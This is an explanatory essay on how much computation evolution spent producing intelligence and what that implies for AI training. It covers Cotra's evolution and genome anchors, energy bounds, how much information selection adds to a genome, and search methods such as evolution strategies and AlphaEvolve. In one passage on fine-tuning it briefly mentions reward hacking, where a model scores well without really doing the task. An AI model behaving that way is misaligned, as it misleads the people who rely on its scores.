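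The printed figure is a thousand times too low. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude twice would produce that figure, though the paper doesn't show the calculation.

The corrected number makes their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough look safer. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years. That gives about 10^31 FLOP/s after a century, which would just reach the printed lower end but is a thousand times below the corrected one.

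To compare these rates with Cotra's total, we multiply them by the number of seconds in a year, which is how long the replay takes. The corrected range is 3×10^41 to 3×10^51 FLOP.

| How the computer models a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Total for a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 3×10^41 to 3×10^42 FLOP |
| Simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 | 3×10^44 FLOP |
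| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the cell's electrical currents | 1.2 million | 4×10^47 FLOP |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | about 3×10^50 to 3×10^51 FLOP |

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is therefore slightly below the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected estimate. It would have appeared well inside their range with the uncorrected low end, which converts to 3×10^38 FLOP.

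Putting the worm estimate in the same terms shows where the rest of the gap comes from. At 302 neurons each, 10^21 worms have about 3×10^23 neurons, and 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom assume about thirty times as many neurons and three times as many seconds, so at 33 FLOP/s per neuron their method would give 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's figure. Anything above 10^43 FLOP in their estimates comes from using more detailed models of neurons.

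We don't know how much detail is necessary, which is also why estimates of the human brain's FLOP/s are so uncertain. A replay of evolution would need animals that behave realistically enough for selection to favour the right ones. It is hard to see why this would require tracking the currents in every branch of every cell, which is a reason to prefer the top half of the table. But 33 FLOP/s is probably too low for an insect neuron, which has many more connections than a worm's.

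### What sunlight allows

Nervous systems get their energy from food, and almost all of that energy originally comes from sunlight. The amount of sunlight reaching the Earth therefore limits how much computation animals can have done, and this limit can be calculated without counting the animals.

The calculation relies on Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

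E = k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4×10^-23 joules per kelvin. Before the erasure, the memory cell could have been in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state whatever it held before. This lowers the cell's entropy by k × ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 3×10^-21 joules per bit. Computations that never discard information can in principle avoid this cost. Wolpert (2016), in *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution*, extends the reasoning from single bits to whole organisms and derives the least energy an organism needs to turn what it senses into what it does.

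Erdil applied the principle to the whole Earth, and Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps. The starting point is an energy budget of 4×10^24 joules a year, roughly the sunlight that the planet absorbs. At 3 K, about the temperature of deep space, this would be enough to erase 10^47 bits a year. Erdil then makes four reductions:

- The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, which takes off two orders of magnitude.
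- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, which takes off two or three.
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the minimum, which takes off four or five.
- Most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, which takes off another two or three.

Together these reductions come to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude and leave 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil uses 10^36, which comes to 10^45 FLOP over a billion years, and describes this as "sufficiently big to be safe". It is generous because the last reduction still leaves between a thousandth and a hundredth of all sunlight. That is about as much as plants and algae capture, or more, and most of what they capture never reaches an animal's nervous system.

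One commenter on the post disputes that brains are far from the physical limit. The commenter argues that brains and chips are mostly wiring, and that moving signals along wires unavoidably uses energy that a count of bit erasures misses. This may well be right about brains, but energy lost in wiring does no extra arithmetic, so it would not mean that evolution performed more FLOP than Erdil allows.

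Ahuja and Schmidt keep the energy budget but replace the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human. A human brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5×10^13 FLOP from each joule. The whole body uses several times as much power to support the same brain, so it gets fewer FLOP per joule. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, gives 2×10^40 FLOP at the body's efficiency and 6×10^40 at the brain's, both slightly below Cotra's figure. They treat these results as upper bounds because they think the average joule of sunlight that reached the Earth produced less computation than a joule of human food does.

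They are only upper bounds, and Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses are much lower, at 2×10^37 and 9×10^37 FLOP. If those guesses are right, Cotra's figure is more than a thousand times too high.

The two upper bounds are less precise than they look. A billion years of absorbed sunlight, converted at the brain's efficiency, would give about 2×10^47 FLOP. Reducing that to 6×10^40 requires assuming that only about one joule in three million went into computation, and the written report doesn't itemise that reduction. Cotra's worms would need about one joule in 600,000 if they were as efficient as human brains. Nobody has measured either share. The result also depends on the uncertain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. But the energy method confirms that 10^41 FLOP is physically possible, with a great deal of energy to spare.

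It also shows that the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range can't be the amount of computation animals' brains performed. Spread over a billion years, 3×10^51 FLOP is 10^35 FLOP/s. At the efficiency of a human brain, that rate would take more than 10,000 times the power the Earth absorbs from the Sun. A computer may need that much arithmetic to imitate every neuron in fine detail, but the neurons themselves used only a tiny fraction of the sunlight.

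### Paying for the environment

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the 10^41 figure often fail to distinguish the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence from the computation people would need to produce it on computers by a similar method. Sunlight limits only the computation evolution used. Simulating a physical process can take much more energy than the process itself, so re-running evolution on computers might use more energy than the Earth has ever received from the sun.

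The difference matters most for the animals' environment. As Shulman and Bostrom put it, evolution had a physically realistic world "for free". Rain fell and predators hunted without anyone computing it, whereas a simulation has to compute all of it.

Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), objects that simulating neurons is not enough. Neurons fire in response to what happens around an animal, so a program that simulates them has to simulate the surroundings as well. Even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, needed a simulated board. Sempere doesn't know how rich a world would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it, but gives two examples of the computing power that simulated worlds need. The video game Minecraft needs a computer with about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion supercomputer for weather forecasting provides 6×10^16 FLOP/s,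 and it simulates only the atmosphere.

Neither example would add much to the total if one computer were enough. Running the weather machine for 10^16 seconds would take 6×10^32 FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude below Cotra's total. Ahuja and Schmidt, using Minecraft and an older atmospheric simulator, likewise find that adding the environment makes no visible difference. But a single copy of Minecraft could hardly provide surroundings for 10^21 worms.

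Suppose instead that the environment gets as much computation as the neurons, which would only double the total. The Earth's surface covers about 5×10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get 2×10^10 FLOP/s, enough for one Minecraft computer per 25 square metres. Each square metre also has to hold two million worms, so each worm's share is only 10^4 FLOP/s. Giving every worm its own Minecraft computer would raise the total to 5×10^48 FLOP. The environment could therefore need anything from a negligible amount of computation to fifty million times as much as the neurons. The amount depends largely on whether the animals can share one set of surroundings, or whether the computer has to work out in detail what each of them sees and touches.

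Ahuja and Schmidt also summarise Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report. Lin lists three things besides neurons that a re-run of evolution would need: a complex environment that resembles the Earth's over the course of evolution, a space of possible brain designs as varied as the one evolution searched, and simulated bodies, with senses and limbs, to connect the brains to the environment. Lin thinks these could account for a significant fraction of the total computation but gives no number. Lin doesn't expect them to hold up AI development, since virtual reality is already quite good.

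The largest figure in the debate comes from a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. Evolution works by changing DNA, the blogger argues, so a true upper bound has to include the molecules. The estimate allows one FLOP per second for each atom, takes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, and multiplies by a million to cover all other life and the environment:

10^10 × 10^28 × 10^6 × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

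The original post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error. They also doubt the inputs. The factor of a million has no stated basis, and one FLOP per atom per second is almost certainly much too low because atoms interact with each other. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so each atom would need around 10^15 updates per simulated second. The estimate also covers only 10^44 atoms, while the Earth has about 10^50. Simulating the whole planet molecule by molecule would take far more than 10^60 FLOP, so the figure is not the upper bound it was supposed to be.

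Few people think that such a simulation would be necessary. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely. AI programs already develop in very abstract worlds, such as games and mathematical proofs. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, whereas natural selection also favored fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. It might also be possible to test an animal's abilities without simulating its whole life. Cotra likewise expects an environment to usually take much less computation to run than the AI that learns in it. In principle, robots could give simulated brains access to the real world, so that no computation would be needed to simulate an environment, but evolution would then have to proceed at the real world's pace.

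This reply is persuasive as a claim about how developers might build AI, but it weakens the link with evolutionary history. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the simplest world that could produce intelligence, and made little progress. They had to decide how large the world should be, which species it could leave out and which quiet periods of history it could skip. They concluded that an estimate built on such decisions would rest on guesses about how much computation evolution might have needed, rather than on how much it used.

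If the 10^41 figure is used as a rough indication of how much searching and learning intelligence requires, the environment matters little. But Sempere had found the figure convincing as a fallback, because if every other method fails, a computer that repeats what evolution did should get the same result. That argument depends on how much computation it would take to repeat evolution, including simulating the environment, and nobody has a good estimate of that total.

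| Estimate | FLOP | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guesses | 2×10^37 and 9×10^37 | What evolution spent, from sunlight and human energy efficiency |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bounds | 2×10^40 and 6×10^40 | The same |
| Cotra | 10^41 | What evolution spent, from nematodes' nervous systems |
| Erdil | 10^45 | A ceiling on what evolution spent, from sunlight and the Landauer limit |
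| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | 3×10^41 to 3×10^51 | Simulating all neurons for a billion years, without an environment |
| Meandering Moose | 10^60 | Simulating living things and some of their surroundings atom by atom |

### Is neural activity the right thing to count?

Most of the information processing in living things happens outside nervous systems. Every cell copies DNA, reads genes and responds to chemical signals, and most cells on Earth belong to organisms without neurons. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) multiplies the information in one bacterium by the number of cells the biosphere replaces each year to get about 10^34 bits per second. Even if one FLOP were equivalent to a thousand bits, this would be a million times the computation of Cotra's worms.

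Other estimates for the whole biosphere differ because they count different things. *Life's Energy and Information* (2020) reports a figure of 10^35 bits per second, which assumes that living things use the energy from photosynthesis as efficiently as physics permits. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (2015) treats reading DNA as processing and estimates up to 10^39 operations per second if all DNA were active. Sunlight could not power that many, so the figure can only describe a theoretical capacity. Estimates for a single brain also depend on what counts as an operation. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) gives 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain if an operation is the firing of a neuron or synapse, and more if it is the release or binding of a signalling molecule.

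The usual reason for ignoring cells is that AI developers don't need to reinvent them. Much of natural selection may have acted on the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, which computers don't need because they run on electricity. On this view, only the structure of nervous systems matters, so the count of evolution's computation can start with the first neurons.

But genes are harder to leave out, because natural selection acts on them and they have to build a brain before it can do anything. The computer scientist Eric Baum argued in 2004 that some developments relevant to AI came before neurons, since the way genomes are organised makes it easier for evolution to find useful changes. Shulman and Bostrom say a simulation should include brain development, but they count only the neurons in their arithmetic. Cotra accepts that for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the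 DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Cotra also thought developers could easily avoid some of evolution's waste, which would have justified a lower figure, but left it at 10^41 partly to make up for omissions like this one, a decision Cotra calls "an easy fudge".

Counting all neural activity may also include far too much. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that training GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP. By Cotra's count, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt doubt that FLOP are a suitable measure of progress towards intelligence, since two seconds of worm activity did not bring evolution as far as GPT-4. Most of the worms' computation controls movement and feeding, and nearly the same wiring is repeated in an enormous number of bodies.

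A count that included only our own recent ancestors would be much smaller. They split from the ancestors of chimpanzees 6 million years ago, or about 2×10^14 seconds. If there were always 10^7 of them, each with a brain as powerful as a modern human's, the total would be 2×10^36 FLOP. Both assumptions overstate the total, yet it is still 50,000 times smaller than Cotra's. But this estimate covers only the computation evolution used to get from an ape to a human, so it is relevant to developers only if they already have something equivalent to an ape's brain.

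Another option is to count the designs evolution tried, ignoring how much each one computed. Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. The number of possible genomes as long as ours has nearly two billion digits, so evolution can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Baum concluded that evolution can't have found intelligence by brute force.

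## Why natural selection is an expensive way to search

Baum's count of creatures shows that evolution did far better than brute force, but an engineer running the same kind of search might do far better still. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways natural selection wastes effort if the goal is to produce intelligence, and they think an engineer could avoid them fairly easily. They admit they don't know whether this would reduce the effort by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

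A saving of 5 orders of magnitude reduces 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, and a saving of 10 reduces it to 10^31. A saving of 25 leaves 10^16, which a single V100 chip could perform in under two minutes. It is hard to believe that so little computation could evolve a human-level mind. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude makes sense only if one starts near the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, around 10^51 FLOP. Much of the computation in that estimate comes from modelling neurons in fine detail, which has nothing to do with how well the search works.

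### Where the effort goes

Natural selection favours intelligence only when it leads to more offspring, and often it doesn't. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young from predation or disease, they have little time to benefit from the ability to learn. Much of the selection that does occur acts on other traits, such as those that immune systems and parasites keep evolving in response to each other. An engineer can avoid most of this by scoring candidates only on tests of intelligence. But the tests are hard to choose, because a search that rewards test scores may produce something that is good at the tests and little else.

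Survival is also a noisy measure of quality. An animal with a slightly better brain may be eaten before it breeds. A standard result in population genetics is that a new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, so the same improvement has to arise about fifty times, on average, before it spreads. An engineer can test each candidate repeatedly, or give all the candidates the same test. Halving the random error takes four times as many trials, which requires more computation, but a trial can be much shorter than an animal's life. Cotra lists making fitness signals less noisy as one of the relatively straightforward ways to improve on evolution.

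Cotra also suggests using smaller populations. Food and space determine how many nematodes there are in the world, and no one designing an experiment would choose 10^21 of them. But cutting the population to 10^9 would not necessarily reduce the computation by twelve orders of magnitude, because large populations come across rare useful mutations sooner, and a smaller one might need many more generations.

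Harmful mutations are a clearer example of waste, because the same ones recur in every generation. Mammals make roughly one copying error per 10^8 letters of DNA per generation. Among eight billion people, each with two copies of the genome, every letter therefore changes about 160 times per generation. Each letter can change to any of three others, so each possible single-letter error occurs about fifty times. Errors that kill the embryo occur about as often as the rest. A computer can record its failures and make fewer changes of a kind that has usually been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection makes no use of such similarities between harmful mutations. If Baum is right that the organisation of the genome makes useful changes easier to find, that may partly offset the waste.

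Local optima are the source of waste that engineers can be least sure of avoiding. A local optimum is a design that every small change makes worse, even though a very different design would be better. In the vertebrate eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. No series of small improvements leads from this design to the more sensible one that octopuses have. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could notice when a search is stuck and make it explore more widely, or could set a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder. This works if a path of gradual improvement exists, but in the world they call Hard Intelligence there is no such path, and better tests would not create one.

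These savings also overlap, so multiplying separate estimates of them would count some of the savings twice. For instance, a large population partly makes up for noisy survival, so some of the saving from using fewer animals comes from removing that noise.

### How much selection can write into a genome

Another way to measure the inefficiency is to ask how much information each generation of selection adds. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. If each pair of parents has N offspring and two of them survive to breed, then selection has chosen one in every N/2, which conveys at most

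log₂(N/2) bits per generation

With four offspring per pair this is one bit, and with sixteen it is three.

The first estimates of how fast natural selection adds information to a genome were similarly low. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura measured the information in a genome by how unlikely the genome was to arise by chance. He estimated that genomes had gained about 0.29 bits per generation, or around 10^8 bits since the Cambrian began 500 million years ago. That is about 12 megabytes, a sixtieth of the 750 megabytes that the human genome can hold.

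In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a similar limit, which he first derived in 1995 and which allows for sexual reproduction. Worden counts only information that shows up in the animals. A species whose members all have blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. All the traits under selection share the total gain, so Worden expects the design of the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. Over the last two million years, at twenty years per generation, that would be less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes.

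Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* brought the one-bit limit into the discussion of AI. It adds that most selection goes into removing copying errors, which leaves less for anything new.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome consists of G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the less fit half dies. If offspring are copies of one parent with a few mutations, the population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, it gains about √G bits, which is 10,000 for a genome with 10^8 useful bits. In a population with random genomes, the number of good bits varies between individuals by roughly √G, so removing the worse half raises the average by a similar amount. Sex then restores the variation for the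 next round by giving each child a random mixture of its parents' bits. Without sex, good mutations in different families can't be combined and have to compete.

Worden calls MacKay's additive model absurd. Whether a protein works depends on how its whole sequence folds, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any of its enzymes fails. Fitness is then more like a product than a sum, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. This is a good objection where evolution has to assemble something new from parts that are useless separately. It is weaker for traits such as height, which depend on many genes with small effects that roughly add up. Genetic studies have found that many traits are like this.

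Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a general bound that explains why the earlier figures differ so much. They define information by comparing evolution with and without selection. If ψ(u) is the probability of an outcome u with selection and φ(u) its probability without, the information is

D = Σ ψ(u) × log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)]

If selection fixes n letters of DNA that would otherwise be random, this gives 2n bits, as one would expect. The most that D can rise in a generation is

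k × N × C

where N is now the size of the population and k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction. C is a measure of how much individuals differ in their expected number of offspring. The bound is a factor of N looser than the early limits. A population gets close to it only when selection on each gene is weak, so that selection shifts the odds slightly at a huge number of places at once. When selection on a gene is strong, the gain falls to as little as one bit per unit of C, which is where the early limits came from.

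Hledík and colleagues consider a population of 10,000 breeding individuals with C at 0.03. The bound is then 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was surely strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

| Estimate | Bits per generation | Generations to write a tenth of the human genome |
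|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 2 billion |
| MacKay, without sex | about 1 | 600 million |
| Hledík and colleagues, upper bound in their example | 600 | 1 million |
| MacKay, with sex and 10^8 useful bits | about 10,000 | 60,000 |

Sex also makes genetic information easier to keep. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), selection can maintain about 1/μ genetic sites against mutation without sex and up to 1/μ² with it, where μ is the mutation rate at each site. At the mammalian rate of 10^-8, the limits are 10^8 and 10^16 sites, and the human genome, with 3×10^9 letters, falls between them. Copying errors therefore limit mammals less severely than Yudkowsky's essay implies.

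The bound is also proportional to the population size, N, so a search can gain at most k × C bits from each individual, however large the population. In the example this is 0.06 bits per animal. If selection is weak and spread over many genes, shrinking the population reduces the information gained in the same proportion as the computation. It reduces the computation needed per bit only where selection is strong and extra animals add little information.

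Biologists have not settled on one measure of the information that natural selection creates. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another, called reproductive information, and offers only a prima facie case for it. But a rough estimate of FLOP per bit is still informative. If 10^41 FLOP of neural activity produced the 10^8 bits in Kimura's estimate, each bit took 10^33 FLOP. If it produced enough bits to fill the entire capacity of the genome, each took about 2×10^31. These figures are too high, because the worms in the total were also accumulating information in their own genomes. Yet even if a million separate lineages had each gained as much as ours, a bit would have taken at least 2×10^25 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-4.

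Evolution also made little use of experience. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, estimates how much language a single line of human ancestors heard or used. At 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, the total is 730 billion words, more than twice the 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Those years span only about 5,000 generations, so at one bit per generation, selection could have kept 5,000 bits, or one for every 146 million words. At 600 bits per generation, it could have kept one for every 240,000 words. Selection keeps so little because a child inherits none of the words its parents heard, while a language model adjusts its parameters after every batch of text.

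### The genome anchor

Natural selection adds information to a genome slowly, but a genome doesn't have to hold very much of it. Evolution searched the space of possible genomes instead of the far larger space of possible brains. Cotra's *genome anchor* estimates how much computation AI developers would need if they could do the same.

The estimate assumes a model that runs on about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's figure for the brain, and has as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5×10^8. It also assumes that the model must acquire an ability that evolution selected for, such as learning efficiently over many years. Whether a change has improved that ability becomes clear only after a long stretch of experience, so each data point is long, about five years on average. Cotra takes the number of data points from the trend in existing machine learning, where larger models need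 more. The median result is about 3×10^33 FLOP, which implies roughly two billion data points:

10^16 FLOP/s × 1.7×10^8 seconds × 2×10^9 data points ≈ 3×10^33 FLOP

This is about 30 million times less than the evolution anchor. Most of the difference comes from assuming that gradient descent would work as well on this problem as on ordinary ones.

Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a model. Ordinary neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, whereas this one would perform more than ten million per parameter per second. Its few parameters would have to control an enormous amount of activity, as genes do, and nobody knows how to write the rules that would let them do so. If it were easy, researchers would already be doing it to save money. It is also unclear whether gradient descent could search such a compact space, where changing one number might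 alter the whole brain.

Mice provide a test of this reasoning because their genome is about as large as ours. Cotra considers a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain, assuming this is enough to learn new video games as well as a person does. If the genome set the number of parameters, training this model would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020, compared with about $200 million for an ordinary network of that size. Despite various attempts, no model of the time could learn a complex new game in a few minutes. Models have since become much better at picking up new tasks, but they did so with far more parameters than a genome has bytes, so their progress doesn't support the genome anchor.

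Cotra finds another reading more plausible, though still doubtful. Developers might train an ordinary large network mostly on short tasks and use the genome only as a guide to how many long, compute-intensive data points they also need.

The number of bytes is only a rough guide. Hledík and colleagues cite evidence that less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection, and only part of that concerns the brain. If we used Kimura's 12 megabytes instead of 750, and data requirements shrank in proportion, the estimate would fall to about 5×10^31 FLOP. On the other hand, a genome needs a cell to read it, and counting the genome's bytes leaves out that machinery.

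### The price of a gradient

Gradient descent takes less computation than natural selection mainly because it gets more information from each trial. Suppose a network has d parameters, written together as θ, and the aim is to raise a score R(θ). A search without access to gradients can change the parameters, run the network and measure the score. Estimating the slope for each parameter separately this way takes d + 1 runs, one for each parameter and one with the parameters unchanged for comparison.

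It is no cheaper to change all the parameters at once. The searcher can add a random vector ε, scaled by a small number σ, and estimate the gradient as

g = ε × [R(θ + σε) − R(θ)] / σ

Averaged over many random vectors, g equals the true gradient. But in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The average squared length of a single estimate is about d times that of the gradient, so nearly all of it is noise. Averaging n estimates divides the noise by n, so it takes about d estimates for the signal to be as strong as the noise.

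Backpropagation computes all d slopes at once. The computer runs the network forward on an example and stores the intermediate results. It then works backwards from the error, using the chain rule to find how much each layer contributed. The backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the whole gradient takes about as much as three forward runs, regardless of the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, random perturbation needs about a billion runs to do the same job, a difference of more than eight orders of magnitude.

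Natural selection can't use backpropagation, which requires a known formula connecting every parameter to the score. No known formula connects a letter of DNA to the number of grandchildren. Engineers do have such a formula for tasks like predicting the next word of a text.

But the eight orders of magnitude don't carry over directly to the evolution anchor. Grimmer derives an equivalence between a Darwinian lineage and noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness, in which small random mutations, filtered by selection, move a lineage uphill on average. If this is right, evolution and gradient descent are more alike than the phrase "blind search" suggests, and they differ mainly in how much computation they need to find a direction that improves the result. That amount depends on how many dimensions matter, which for evolution is the number of useful ways to vary a genome rather than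 the number of synapses in a brain.

### When small populations are enough

Experiments with *evolution strategies* show how misleading a simple count of dimensions can be. These methods train a network by random perturbation. The computer makes a population of N slightly altered copies, scores each one, and moves the parameters towards the copies that did well:

new θ = old θ + α × average of (r × ε)

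Here α sets the size of the step, ε is a copy's random alteration and r is that copy's score relative to the rest of the population. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train networks to play Atari video games. The method uses no backpropagation, yet it needed only three to ten times as much data to match a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions.

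Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to fine-tune models with billions of parameters, adjusting every parameter. Fine-tuning means giving further training to a model that already works. Until then, researchers had widely believed that the method would not work on large language models. Compared with established reinforcement learning methods, evolution strategies did better when the reward came late, gave steadier results across different starting models and were less prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

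The population was only 30. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a follow-up that compares the range of problems such models can solve, notes that people had long assumed the method needed a population of thousands. The argument from dimensions implies that 30 random directions out of a billion should reveal almost nothing about the gradient.

The likely explanation is that far fewer than a billion dimensions matter in fine-tuning. A trained language model already has most of the abilities it needs, and many different small changes will bring them out. The competing method, reinforcement learning, was also weaker than it sounds. It uses backpropagation, but the reward comes from outside the network and has no formula, so the method has to use a sample of attempts to estimate which choices earned the reward. That estimate is noisy too, especially when a single reward arrives after a long series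 of choices.

Qiu and colleagues started from models that gradient descent had already trained to predict text. Small populations were enough to improve these capable models, but that doesn't mean blind search could rival gradient descent in the first stage of training, which starts from random parameters and uses the most compute. Evolution also worked on animals that already functioned, though. If useful changes to a working brain are similarly plentiful, selection may have been more efficient than the mathematics of random directions implies, and an engineer would have less computation to save.

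### Searching for a good learner

Evolution also did a different job from gradient descent. It produced brains that could learn to perform tasks, whereas a training run produces a network that can perform them. Grimmer models the selection pressure for learning by assuming that every failure in childhood carries some chance of death. The logarithm of a child's chance of survival is then a sum over all the stages of its learning, so selection favours children who improve quickly, not only those who end up skilled. Biologists call this pressure towards fast learning the Baldwin effect.

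In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated this with small neural networks. They trained each network in a population briefly by gradient descent, then scored it. The best networks had offspring, which inherited their parent's parameters from *before* training, with some random changes. As in animals, the offspring did not inherit what their parent had learned. One task was to match items such as "canary" with attributes such as "can fly". A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 passes through the data to master this task, while a network from a population that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

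With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each, the search used 40 million passes to save each later learner about 1,450. Some 28,000 learners would have to use the result before the passes saved matched the passes spent on the search. Evolution could make up for such a large search because billions of animals go on to use any improvement in a species' brain. A developer can similarly spread the computation over many uses by copying a model.

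The experiment is weak evidence about real brains. *eLife*, which published it with its reviews, rated the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that trained a little, received random changes and trained again, since it wasn't clear how much selection contributed. Another called the method a rediscovery and pointed to work from 2017 onwards, including MAML, a technique that finds good starting parameters by gradient descent. MAML lets an engineer avoid blind search even here, by calculating how a change in the starting point would affect the result of learning. But the calculation has to run through every step of the learning, so it becomes harder as the learning gets longer. Backpropagation therefore has its smallest advantage over evolution when the goal is to find something that learns well over years, which is what developers need to find under the genome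 anchor.

### When a model proposes the changes

An engineer can also keep the evolutionary loop but replace the random mutations. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and generates changes to them, other software runs and scores the results, and the better programs go back into the pool for the next round. One of its early results was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, came from a method published in 1969.

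AlphaEvolve falls between blind search and design. Selection works as it does in nature, and nobody has to know in advance what the answer looks like, but the variations are educated guesses. A language model trained on a lot of code rarely produces a change that stops a program from running, and it can alter several parts together, which is how a search gets out of a local optimum. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with a weaker model, needed millions of suggestions per problem, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. Better guesses thus cut the number of trials by a factor of about a thousand, although each suggestion from a larger model costs more.

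That figure doesn't include training the language model or producing the human programming it learned from. The method also needs a quick and reliable automatic score. General intelligence is hard to check in this way, unlike a multiplication procedure, and using a system like AlphaEvolve instead of a genetic algorithm doesn't make it easier to decide what to reward.

### Birds, aeroplanes and the cost of the product

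Moravec and other optimists hold that human engineering is already far better than evolution in some areas and will soon overtake it in the rest. Their favourite example is flight, where people got from the first gliders to jet engines in about a century, and an airliner now carries hundreds of people at more than ten times the speed of a goose. But unlike an airliner, a goose grows from an egg, repairs itself and gets its energy from grass.

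Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on the biological anchors report, compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. According to Cotra's summary, the human products tended to be worse by one to three orders of magnitude in energy use and by three to five in the cost of making them. This was a single brief survey, and its result depends on which artefacts one pairs with which organisms, but it is enough to show that engineered products are not always better than evolved ones. Engineered products are often faster or more powerful, or do something no animal does, but are less efficient.

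Cotra uses the survey as one reason to expect machines to need more computation than brains, both to run and to train. But the survey compares finished products, so it provides little evidence about the effort needed to find their designs. The Wright brothers needed only a few years and a wind tunnel, though their aeroplane flew much worse than a bird. AI developers could similarly find a workable design with a tiny fraction of evolution's effort, then use a thousand times more computation than biology does to train it. A penalty of three to five orders of magnitude hardly matters if better search saves 25, but it could use up most or all of the gain if better search saves only five.

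## What engineered AI has cost, and what it inherited

AI developers have been searching for decades, so there is now some evidence of how much effort an engineer's search takes. Outsiders can estimate much of the computation involved.

### The largest training runs

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, xAI's 2025 language model, and took about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 5,000 times the 2019 record, held by AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. It is also about 500 times the lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP, but the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is about 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's training run.

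Developers rarely publish these figures, so there may have been larger runs, and the largest run doesn't necessarily produce the best model. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including training after the initial stage on text. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even if they used ten times as much compute as Grok 4, they would still be 13 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

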